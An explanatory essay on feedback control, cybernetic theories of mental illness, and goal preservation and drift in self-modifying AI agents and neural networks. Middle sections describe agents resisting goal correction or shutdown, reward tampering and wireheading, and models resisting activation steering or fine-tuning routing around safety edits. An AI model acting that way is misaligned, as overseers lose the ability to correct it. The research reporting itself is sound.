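| 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 5 | −5 | 20 | 15 |

If both machines have gain *g*, the temperature *T* changes at each step by *g*(10 − *T*) + *g*(20 − *T*), or *g*(30 − 2*T*), which is zero only when *T* is 15. At that temperature, A still reduces its output by 5*g* at every step and B increases its output by the same amount, so the room stays at 15 while the machines work harder and harder against each other.

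This can't last, because real machines have limits. If neither can heat or cool by more than 20 degrees, B reaches its limit at step 5. A continues to cool, so the room falls to 12.5 degrees, then 11.25, and eventually settles at 10. But if A can cool by only 5 degrees, both machines reach their limits at step 5. The room is still at 15, but nothing is holding it there. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 12, it stays at 12, because neither machine can change its output in the direction it needs to. Both controllers still work, but anywhere between 10 and 20 degrees they stay at their limits and can't correct a disturbance.

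They can also make each other unstable. With a gain of 1.5, either machine would settle by itself. Together, both would respond to every change in temperature, giving a total gain of 3, and the swings would double at each step.

The psychologist William Powers made conflict of this kind central to perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as the control of perceptions. In his account, two control systems in one person can have different target levels for the same perception. Each then counteracts the other's effects as a disturbance, and the person may lose control of that perception. The anarchic hand that undoes the other hand's work is an unusually visible example.

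*The Take Control Course*, which explains the reasoning behind a group therapy based on the theory, describes a more ordinary conflict. An anxious mother wanted to let her daughter do normal things but also wanted to keep her safe, so she was reluctant to let her leave the house. Many parents balance these two wishes. According to the theory, distress comes from a conflict that lasts. Many studies have found that people whose goals conflict more have more depression and anxiety, and in some the conflict predicted later problems. A minority found no link. The overall pattern fits the theory, but depression could also make a person's goals seem harder to reconcile.

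### Testing what a system controls

Powers also devised a test for finding which variable a system is controlling. An observer picks a variable the system might be controlling, disturbs it, and works out how far it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it moves much less than that, something is probably opposing the disturbance. The observer then looks for the source of the opposition, and checks that the system can sense the variable and that control fails when it can't.

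In a well-known demonstration, two people each hold one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together, and one has to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Suppose the bands are identical and the other person moves her end 10 centimetres away. If he did nothing, the knot would move 5 centimetres, but it hardly moves because he pulls his end 10 centimetres the other way. His hand has moved a long way and is now 20 centimetres further from hers, so he can't be controlling the position of his hand or its distance from hers.

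Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that psychologists and neuroscientists often miss this kind of control because they treat behaviour as an effect of earlier causes. In the demonstration, where he moves his hand in response to a given pull from her depends on where the dot is. An experimenter who recorded only the two hands would find a good correlation and could easily conclude that her pull is a stimulus and his pull is the response, missing the purpose.

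A marble in a bowl may pass the first part of the test, but it fails the later part because it has no sensor to block.

However, the test can give the wrong set point when controllers conflict. In the room with two machines, the temperature returns to 15 degrees after a draught, at least until one machine reaches its limit, and it stops returning if someone disconnects both thermometers. An observer would conclude that the set point was 15, although nobody had set either machine to 15. To find the real set points, the observer would have to switch off one machine at a time and see the room move to 10 or 20. Watching the machines' outputs would also help, because a single controller at its set point doesn't need to keep working harder.

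### Mental illness as a failure to adapt

Some psychologists now use feedback to define mental illness. In 2018, DeYoung and Krueger proposed a theory of psychopathology based on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves in pursuit of goals. The theory, which they later defended in *A cybernetic perspective on the nature of psychopathology*, defines psychopathology as a persistent failure to move towards one's goals, caused by a failure to find effective new goals, interpretations or strategies when the existing ones don't work.

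The definition requires both halves, so someone who fails repeatedly but keeps finding sensible new approaches is not ill by this standard. Illness is more like a jammed switch in the homeostat than a magnet that has swung out of range.

The theory is an alternative to defining illness as a statistical abnormality or a disease of the brain. If every large departure from the average were a disorder, exceptional talent would be one. Some people also score high on almost any list of symptoms without the suffering or impairment that people normally call illness. DeYoung and Krueger therefore treat unusual brain function as a risk factor that is neither necessary nor sufficient for illness.

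The theory builds on DeYoung's *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (2014), which treats personality traits as differences in how people's evolved goal-seeking mechanisms are set. According to *Structural equation modeling of the associations between amygdala activation, personality, and internalizing*, some traits in DeYoung's theory, such as conscientiousness, contribute to stability in pursuing goals, while others, such as openness, contribute to plasticity, the flexibility to adapt or find new goals. An extreme of either can threaten the other. The homeostat has a similar problem, because it can switch away from a setting too early or too late.

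Hopwood and Schwaba (2018), in *Connections to, Implications of, and Directions for a Cybernetic Theory of Psychopathology*, are broadly sympathetic to DeYoung and Krueger's cybernetic theory but think it leaves out harm to other people. A psychopath who gets what he wants is not failing at his goals, and DeYoung and Krueger regard preventing his behaviour as mainly a legal matter. Hopwood and Schwaba would keep distress to others as a possible sign of disorder. They also mention a woman who violently insisted on stopping dialysis so that she could go home for a drink, although stopping meant certain death. She pursued this goal with great determination, so under the theory she counts as ill only if it was defeating other goals that mattered more to her. Judging that requires a way to rank a person's goals, and Hopwood and Schwaba end by calling for better methods of measuring them.

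Hopwood and Schwaba also raise the problem of obstacles outside the person, such as poverty, which can block someone's goals as effectively as anxiety can. DeYoung and Krueger accept that society can contribute to mental illness but deny that it provides the criteria for it. Hopwood and Schwaba ask why a lack of power and privilege shouldn't count towards a diagnosis, particularly when people need one to get treatment. Counting it would help people get care, but it would also blur the distinction between a person who can't adapt and one who has never had a chance to succeed.

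The apathetic patients described earlier are a harder case for the theory. If the woman who stopped reading and knitting has lost those goals altogether, she isn't failing to reach them, and she seems to count as healthy under the definition. DeYoung and Krueger could reply that she still has other goals, such as a good relationship with her family, and that her inactivity interferes with them. That may be true of her, but it is hard to say the same of the professor who told his neurologist that nothing was on his mind.

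### Where set points come from

A feedback loop can explain how a room stays at 20 degrees, but not why someone chose 20. Another loop may set that target. A driver who is late for work wants to overtake, and this changes the road position that her steering maintains. Powers arranged control systems in levels like this, with higher ones setting the targets of those below. Each higher target then needs explaining too, and at some point the explanation has to be something other than another loop.

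For Ashby, that point is natural selection. He argues that genes need not specify an animal's reactions in detail, only a few things, including which variables are essential, what their limits are, and that the nervous system should reorganise itself before the variables reach those limits. Del Giudice and Haltigan (2021), in *An integrative evolutionary framework for psychopathology*, object that cybernetic theories of mental disorder usually stop at individual behaviour and leave out evolution, the ultimate source of biological functions. This criticism largely does not apply to Ashby's theory.

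The criticism has more force against DeYoung and Krueger. Del Giudice and Haltigan point out that natural selection favoured panic and disgust as defences even though they feel bad, so a person's suffering or thwarted plans need not mean that any mechanism has broken. A defender of the cybernetic theory can answer that it is easier to tell whether someone is making progress towards their goals than why a trait evolved. Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by "function".

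Evolution also explains some set points much better than others. It can account for the limits on body temperature, but only very indirectly for why one person takes up knitting and another collects music. Experiments rarely help, because the experimenter usually supplies the goal, as in the rubber-band task. *What's the Goal?* criticizes computational research on mental illness for this and calls for tasks in which people can set and revise their own goals.

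A system that can revise its goals can also easily get rid of an error by changing the goal. The owner of a cold house can fix the boiler or turn the thermostat down to the room's current temperature. Since DeYoung and Krueger count finding effective new goals as part of mental health, they need a way to distinguish a sensible change of goal from giving up.

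## Agents that rewrite themselves

A program that could edit its own goal could settle for less, like the owner of the cold house. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost every advanced system would instead protect its utility function from change. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same argument, gives the example of an agent that loves books. The agent can foresee that if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it now wants, so it has a reason to refuse. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would object even to a milder change, such as a new utility function that also valued checkers, because it would then play less chess.

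Omohundro allows a few exceptions, which fit the argument because in each one changing the agent's goals serves its present goals. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent facing a dangerous rival might give itself a desire for revenge and let the rival see it, as a deterrent. A system facing shutdown might accept a new goal that preserves some of the old one.

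*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises the philosophical objection that dropping a goal is not irrational, even though it makes the agent worse at achieving that goal. The argument is that an agent that drops a goal does not neglect any goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own. This seems right about a goal that simply lapses, but less convincing about an agent that considers the change beforehand, because it still has the goal when it decides.

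### The condition for keeping a goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at every step what to do in the world and which policy or utility function to use at the next step, with no limits on the changes it can make.

The agent also cares less about outcomes the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.9, an outcome worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. If the agent can get at most 1 per step, its discounted total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

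Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that scores every outcome as 1. Suppose that the program now averages 0.6 per step, and that it would average 0.1 by its old standard if it stopped caring about chess. (These figures are invented.) Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

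| How the program values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have later | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| By its present goal, foreseeing how it will play | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues distinguish hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. The hedonistic agent replaces its goal with one that will rate every outcome highly. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its goal and replacing it, and might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

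The theorem covers realistic agents that start out choosing perfectly. Any policy such an agent adopts later will do as well, by the original utility function, as the policy it began with. This is because the agent foresees when a possible successor policy would choose badly in some situation that might arise. Adopting that policy would have a lower expected value than keeping the current one, so the agent rejects it. The next policy therefore also chooses perfectly, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor.

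An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent would modify itself only if the change strictly increased its expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their agent may also make changes that leave its expected value the same.

They describe it as "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the definition builds in the right standard. The theorem is more useful as a warning to designers, who could easily build one of the other two kinds. But a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specify the wrong goal, and it may switch off its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected score. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal method for converting a goal into one that gives an agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels.

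### How a small error can grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem when an agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways: it makes worse choices than it could, has an inaccurate utility function, holds inaccurate beliefs about the world, or discounts the future too steeply.

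Only the first lets the loss grow exponentially. Suppose that an agent accepts any plan whose total discounted value is within *ε* of the best. If a change will cost it *δ* at step *t*, that loss counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* at step 1, where *γ* is the discount factor. The agent can therefore accept the change as long as

*δ* ≤ *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1)

With a tolerance of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can accept a change that will cause a loss of about 8.2 twenty steps later, because 1/0.9^20 is about 8.2. This limit rises by a ninth with each further step until it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved.

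Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At each step it chooses its next policy and takes either a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. With the figures above, it takes the good action for 22 steps, then switches to the bad one forever. Measured from the first step, the switch loses 0.98 in value, which is within the agent's tolerance. The agent could still take the good action at any time, so it has kept the capability but stopped pursuing the goal. A tolerance ten times smaller would only postpone the switch to step 45.

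An agent that couldn't modify itself would apply its tolerance again at every step and never lose more than 1. Self-modification removes that protection because the first policy chooses a successor that doesn't have to stay within the same tolerance.

The other three imperfections don't grow, because those agents still choose perfectly by their own lights. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function will reject any successor that serves that function less well, so its error stays the same size. The table shows the largest possible losses with a discount factor of 0.9:

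| Imperfection | Largest loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Accepts plans up to 1 short of the best | 8.2 at step 21, 10 from step 23 |
| Scores each step up to 0.01 wrongly | 0.2 at any step |
| Gets the probability of what it will see next wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at any step |
| Discounts too steeply | Fixed by the two discount factors |

These are worst cases, since an agent with random errors would probably not choose the one successor that wastes its whole tolerance. The result also matters only to someone who cares about step 23 as much as step 1. If the designers actually discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, they have lost less than 1. But designers often add a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, and then the later collapse is a real loss to them.

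Self-modification can also damage an agent's abilities while leaving its goal intact. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that sorts numbers into two classes using a polynomial, and that raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on its training data. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points, even random ones, so the score may keep rising while the learner gets no better at classifying new numbers.

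Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent is still guaranteed to learn, whatever the data, if and only if the complexity of everything it can turn itself into stays bounded. They propose capping complexity and accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin. An agent without the guarantee may still learn, since large neural networks often learn well even when they could memorise all their training data.

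### Drift that nobody chooses

These results are about changes that an agent chooses. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways that ordinary learning could change a goal without the agent choosing the change. In one of these, motivation drift, the system comes to value different things. For example, people first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself because it reliably predicts rewards.

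In representation drift, the goal stays the same but the system changes its idea of what the goal refers to. Someone who wants to protect pets may decide that cows are pets too. A machine built to make diamonds might misapply its definition of a diamond once it learns about quarks. Similarly, Ashby's machine with the altered sensor kept its limits but held the outside quantity at a new value.

Herd and colleagues argue that permanently fixing an agent's goal in code, the obvious way to prevent motivation drift, makes representation drift more dangerous. A Christian who loses his faith often goes on helping the poor because helping has come to matter to him in its own right. An agent whose only goal was to obey God would have no other goal to act on if it stopped believing in God. Flexible values may therefore protect a system when its understanding of the world changes, but these values can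 also drift.

Their evidence is mostly analogy with people. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives a more direct example. Language models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Neither the developers nor the model had to choose this result. The cause could be a change in the models' goals or in what they treated as harmful, and a lower safety score doesn't show which.

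### Taking over the reward signal

Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won. If its utility depends on that count, the robot can increase the number without playing. If its utility instead depends on actually winning games, changing the number gains it nothing. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres gave up food and sex to keep pressing a button.

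Such a rat works hard for the stimulation, unlike the apathetic patients who sat all day on a bench or in an armchair. A robot that had taken over its counter might also work hard, for example to stop anyone resetting it. An experimenter could lock the counter and see whether the robot looked for another way in. If it did, it would still be goal-directed, although it had stopped playing chess. It might not even have a new goal, since its utility function may have specified a high number all along.

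A program that scores every outcome as 1, including being switched off, has no reason to prefer one action to another or to avoid shutdown. But if it can collect its score only while it is running, it has a strong reason to stay on. Everitt and colleagues mention both an agent that doesn't care about shutdown and one that cares only about survival, but leave open when each would occur.

Their theorem doesn't rule out reward tampering. A realistic agent keeps its utility function, but if that function depends on a number the agent receives, the agent may still alter the number. The theorem also doesn't rule out what Herd and colleagues call representation hacking, in which an agent that values rabbits builds a simulation full of them because real rabbits take more effort.

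Herd and colleagues doubt that the full remedy, judging every option by the agent's present goals, is practical. The agent would have to predict what the world would be like and then evaluate the prediction, which takes a lot of computing. People seem to do this for only some decisions and otherwise rely on a learned sense of what is rewarding. That sense can respond to just the idea of a new pleasure, which may be why people are vulnerable to drugs. As a compromise, Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a learned sense of reward, which is quicker, to direct its thoughts and use full prediction to approve its actions.

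### Language models that edit their own instructions

The theorems assume an agent with an explicit utility function and complete control over its own program. Most language-model agents have neither. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems in which the underlying model stays frozen and the agent can change only its prompts, tools and other code, so its trained habits remain after any rewrite.

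In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared it had finished. Two Claude models chose to stop in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs, and in another it was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions.

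Every model did some runs with no assigned goal, some with an instruction to make itself happier, and some with an instruction to make itself better. Stroganov took a sample of the changes that five of the models adopted in the "make itself better" runs and tested them by a standard close to the one in Everitt's theorem. The model answered a question under the old prompt and under the new one. Then the same model, running the old prompt, chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

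| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 seems to have adopted changes that were worse by its own earlier standard, as Tětek's imperfect chooser does. But the 8-to-3 split could easily be due to chance. The test also compared each prompt only with the one just before it, so it can't show whether losses build up.

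The values that the models wrote into their prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, lasted through more than 100 revisions. This is limited evidence that the models preserved their goals, because it concerns the text of the prompts and not the models' behavior. The same frozen model also wrote every version in a run, so it may have kept repeating values it learned in training. When a model was told to make itself happier, 8 of the 18 final prompts no longer mentioned a user.

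In a second experiment, the agents also had a task. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short value statements, some favouring bold changes and others caution. The agents then improved a program over 15 sessions. On a problem from a programming contest, the bold agents did best and the cautious ones worst. When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values, the spread in scores shrank to about a third of its previous size. Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

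The agents did not preserve their initial values, but this may not contradict Omohundro. Those values were about how to work, and the agents also had the goal of raising a score. A cautious agent that gave up some caution for a better score may have been serving its more important goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bold agents' scores fell when they could revise their values.

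Restoring an agent's original self-description may not undo the effects of changing it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with an agent whose self-description called for cautious answers. The experimenter changed the description to favour quick, decisive ones, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. The paper reports that some of the drift remained. Reading only the restored description would not have revealed it.

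Monitoring changes in the text can also raise false alarms. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. In Stroganov's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in each new GPT-4o prompt were new, yet the judge could not reliably tell the resulting answers apart.

None of these experiments let an agent retrain the model it runs on or rebuild the process that selects its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that once an agent has changed that process, any guarantee about the old process needs checking again. It is still unknown how well authorised goals survive many rounds of such changes in language-model systems.

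## Neural networks steered, cut or compressed

Stroganov's agents could change only the text that a model reads, but researchers can also change what happens inside the model. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers, known as a direction, to the activations at one layer while the network runs. The right direction can push a language model towards a particular topic or tone. Steering doesn't change the trained weights, so researchers can remove the disturbance at any time, unlike the damage from a stroke.

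To choose a steering direction, researchers need to know what it represents. One way to find out is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as cooking terms. Steering along a feature's direction *d* replaces the activations *a* with *a* + *bd*, where *b* sets the strength of the change.

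McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used this method to distract models from a question. They asked five models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. As a model answered, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question on every token (a word or part of a word). They excluded features that are normally active in answers to the same question.

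Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100. If an answer contained an explicit restart, such as "Wait, that's not right", the grader scored the attempts before and after it separately. In one example, the question was how to calculate a probability, and the boosted feature represented positions of the body. Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, though it still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

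### Getting back to the question

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. In 3.8% of its steered answers, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other four models did this in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers, and average scores were around 90, so the models could answer these questions. McKenzie and colleagues call the recovery "endogenous steering resistance" because it comes from within the model.

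This model recovered with its weights unchanged and while it was still being steered, unlike the homeostat, which recovered from a fault by changing its own connections. However, the model never restarted in more than nine in ten of its steered answers. About half of the restarts improved on the first attempt, but this test of success is lenient, because a second attempt that was no better on average would also beat the first about half the time.

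On the other hand, the grader counted only restarts that the model stated explicitly, so it missed any answer that gradually returned to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second grader to detect gradual recovery, but it reported far more than a human rater did, and they did not rely on it.

Size may explain why only one model recovered often, but that model also differed from the others in its training. All five models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would respond. Recovery does not seem to depend on sparse autoencoders. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from Wikipedia article titles, it recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers.

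Recovery also depends on the strength of the steering, and happens at intermediate strengths. Weak steering leaves the answer on topic, with nothing to correct, while very strong steering makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. McKenzie and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on first attempts. They also tested ten strengths, applying each one equally to every feature. Restarts were most common, at 2.7%, when the steering was slightly weaker than the usual setting, and most likely to succeed, at 83%, when it was weaker still.

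### Silencing features and adding a reminder

To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues paired questions with the right answers and then with answers to other questions, and looked for features whose activity differed. They found 26 and silenced them during steering. In a separate test, they silenced no features but added a sentence to the question telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic.

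| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features silenced | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features silenced | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Reminder added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The random features were about as active as the selected ones, so the drop in restarts is not just a result of silencing active features. First attempts were no worse, which suggests that the selected features affect restarting and not the ability to answer. But three-quarters of restarts remained, so the model can also restart without these features.

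As a group, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages before a restart as in answers that needed no correction. But about half of them were, if anything, more active when the answer matched the question, and silencing either half reduced restarts. So McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors for off-topic text. When they repeated the test on 20 new questions, restarts fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, but successful restarts fell only from about 12 to 9 in some 240 answers, which could easily be chance.

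The reminder had a larger effect than the silencing. People in Duncan's letter task also began to follow a rule they had been ignoring after the experimenter drew their attention to it. In the model, however, the reminder did not improve first attempts, and about half of the restarts succeeded with or without it. It seems to have made the model try again more often without making each try more effective. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it may also have made phrases like "wait" more likely for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

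### What triggers a restart, and what keeps the answer on topic

A model might restart its answer because something inside it detects the steering, or because its input now includes the off-topic text it has written, such as a passage about body positions in an answer about probability. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own reply.

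Without steering, the model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of replies that contained off-topic text, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. In comparable replies with steering, it restarted in 2% to 3%, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model does not need to detect the steering itself. The difference in restart rates is less reliable because, to get long off-topic passages, the researchers had to use questions on which the steered model had not restarted early, which lowered its rate.

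A second control tested whether a few sentences on the right topic are enough to keep a steered model on topic after it restarts. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered and compared them with two other kinds of steered answer, using a simpler relevance score. Answers that started from scratch scored 8.7, those that continued an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. The on-topic passages were written without steering and matched the length of the model's own corrections.

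An on-topic opening accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from something inside the model that resists the steering, or the correction might be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage. Selection could also explain some of it, because the paper defines a recovery as an answer that improved, while the comparison answers were not chosen for going well. The experiment is better evidence that on-topic text is not the whole explanation than it is for any particular mechanism.

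Of the five outcomes of damage, the effect of steering is most like the one in which a goal no longer governs behaviour. The model can still answer the question, which remains in its input, but the boosted feature determines what it writes. The corrected answers still contain traces of the other topic, so there is also some competition, as in the case of the man with the scissors.

Training can make a model restart its answers more often without making the restarts more likely to help. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of an answer going off topic, admitting it and starting again. They trained it only on the correction, so that it would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They tried only one training method and did not steer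 the model during training, so a different method might work better.

Models can also learn to report steering without learning to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models that learned to detect steering directions, including ones absent from their training. The best model detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Yet on a test of factual questions, steering affected the models 4 to 25 percentage points more than it had before they were trained to detect it.

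Resistance could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also defeat steering that developers use for safety. McKenzie and colleagues note that the model cannot distinguish the two. Further training can also weaken steering, even when developers have built it into the weights. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* reports that when the training data contradicted the steered behaviour, much of the original behaviour came back, although training had undone less than 2% of the edit. The models seem to have developed routes around the edit. A developer who checked only the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the steering still worked.

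### Cutting out a part

Researchers often use ablation, removing or silencing part of a network to see what it contributed. It has the same weakness as a lesion study, because the rest of the system may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how a language model completes facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which carries information between words, with its output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. Other layers that normally suppress the most likely answer also suppressed it less.

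Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, silenced single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and measured how much the rest of the network compensated on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next word, but silencing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The compensation varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

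Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed part came from a routine step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a part usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, without any other part having to take over the missing part's job.

Compensation can also hide the parts responsible for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups in GPT-2, a small language model. They seemed unimportant when silenced one at a time in the intact network, but ranked near the top in importance once the researchers had removed the three main heads.

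Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups do not switch on at all. In their account, some units push against the answer all the time, in proportion to the signal from a main unit, and ablation merely removes the reason for the push. They describe a unit's contribution to the answer as

*E*(*λ*) = *o* + *γλ*

where *λ* is the strength of the main signal (1 when it is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed), *o* is what the unit contributes regardless of that signal, and *γ* is how strongly the signal affects it. Suppose that *o* is 1 and *γ* is −3. In the intact network the unit contributes −2, so it opposes the answer. When the signal disappears it contributes 1, and it looks as if it has come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

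If this account is right, the unit should contribute −0.5 at half strength, whereas a true backup might do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each unit's contribution at three signal strengths, then tested strengths in between. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the unit's range. Across four models, 68 of the 81 units tested responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

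That is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the one main task they used, judging whether statements were true. They had also selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda found much messier compensation in ordinary text and doubted that it had a single explanation, and the new result doesn't prove them wrong about such text. It fits Coltheart's assumption that damage adds nothing new, since the units that seem to repair the network were active before the damage.

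All these ablations tested a capability, such as recalling a fact or predicting a word, and the capability partly survived. None of the models had to pursue anything over several steps, so the experiments can't show whether a goal would survive the same way. But they do show that a removed part may have been important even if the model keeps pursuing a goal without it.

### Redirecting a network in a maze

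A maze-solving network is a better place to look for a change of goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

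A formula based on three distances, including the distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes parted, correctly predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

At one layer of the network, the activations form 128 grids that roughly map onto the maze. The researchers found that 11 of these grids tracked the position of the cheese. They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a spot of their choice. The network could still find its way through the maze, but it often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

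The network may have kept the same goal but had false information about where the cheese was, though its behavior looks as if the goal had been replaced. Ashby's machine with the altered sensor held a new value for a similar reason. Another edit to the network supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the network ran. The network then sought the cheese much less, and in many cases behaved as if it could not see any.

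The edits also had limits. It was harder to steer the network to spots far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Adding a direction for the top right-hand corner to the network's activations made it more likely to go there, but subtracting it made no difference, so the direction does not simply control the strength of a goal. The experiment shows that someone can redirect a small network without retraining it, which is easier than working out from its activations what goal it is pursuing.

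### Compressing an agent

Developers compress language models to save memory and money, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so quantization rounds every weight. Rounding billions of weights could affect any part of a model's behaviour, including the goals it pursues, although nobody intends it to change those goals.

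*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on tests of using tools and planning the steps of a task, but 10% to 15% on more realistic tasks, such as text adventures and simulated science experiments. The models may still have been able to plan but been worse at carrying a plan through. Or the realistic tasks may have been harder, and so more sensitive to the same damage, like the rare words in Davies's example.

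A more detailed study, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a final score can show none of the damage. In the study, models acted as customer service agents for a simulated phone company, and each model tried 114 tasks four times. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B, the model that changed most.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with repair prompt |
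|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Calls to tools it did not have | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per task | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| Recovery rate after a failed call | 55% | 55% | 52% |

The 4-bit model completed almost as many tasks, although calls to unavailable tools made up twice as large a share of its total. The test ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, which usually leaves the model enough room to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results as if only two failures were allowed, the gap in completed tasks grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They used existing records, so a model run under the stricter limit might behave differently.

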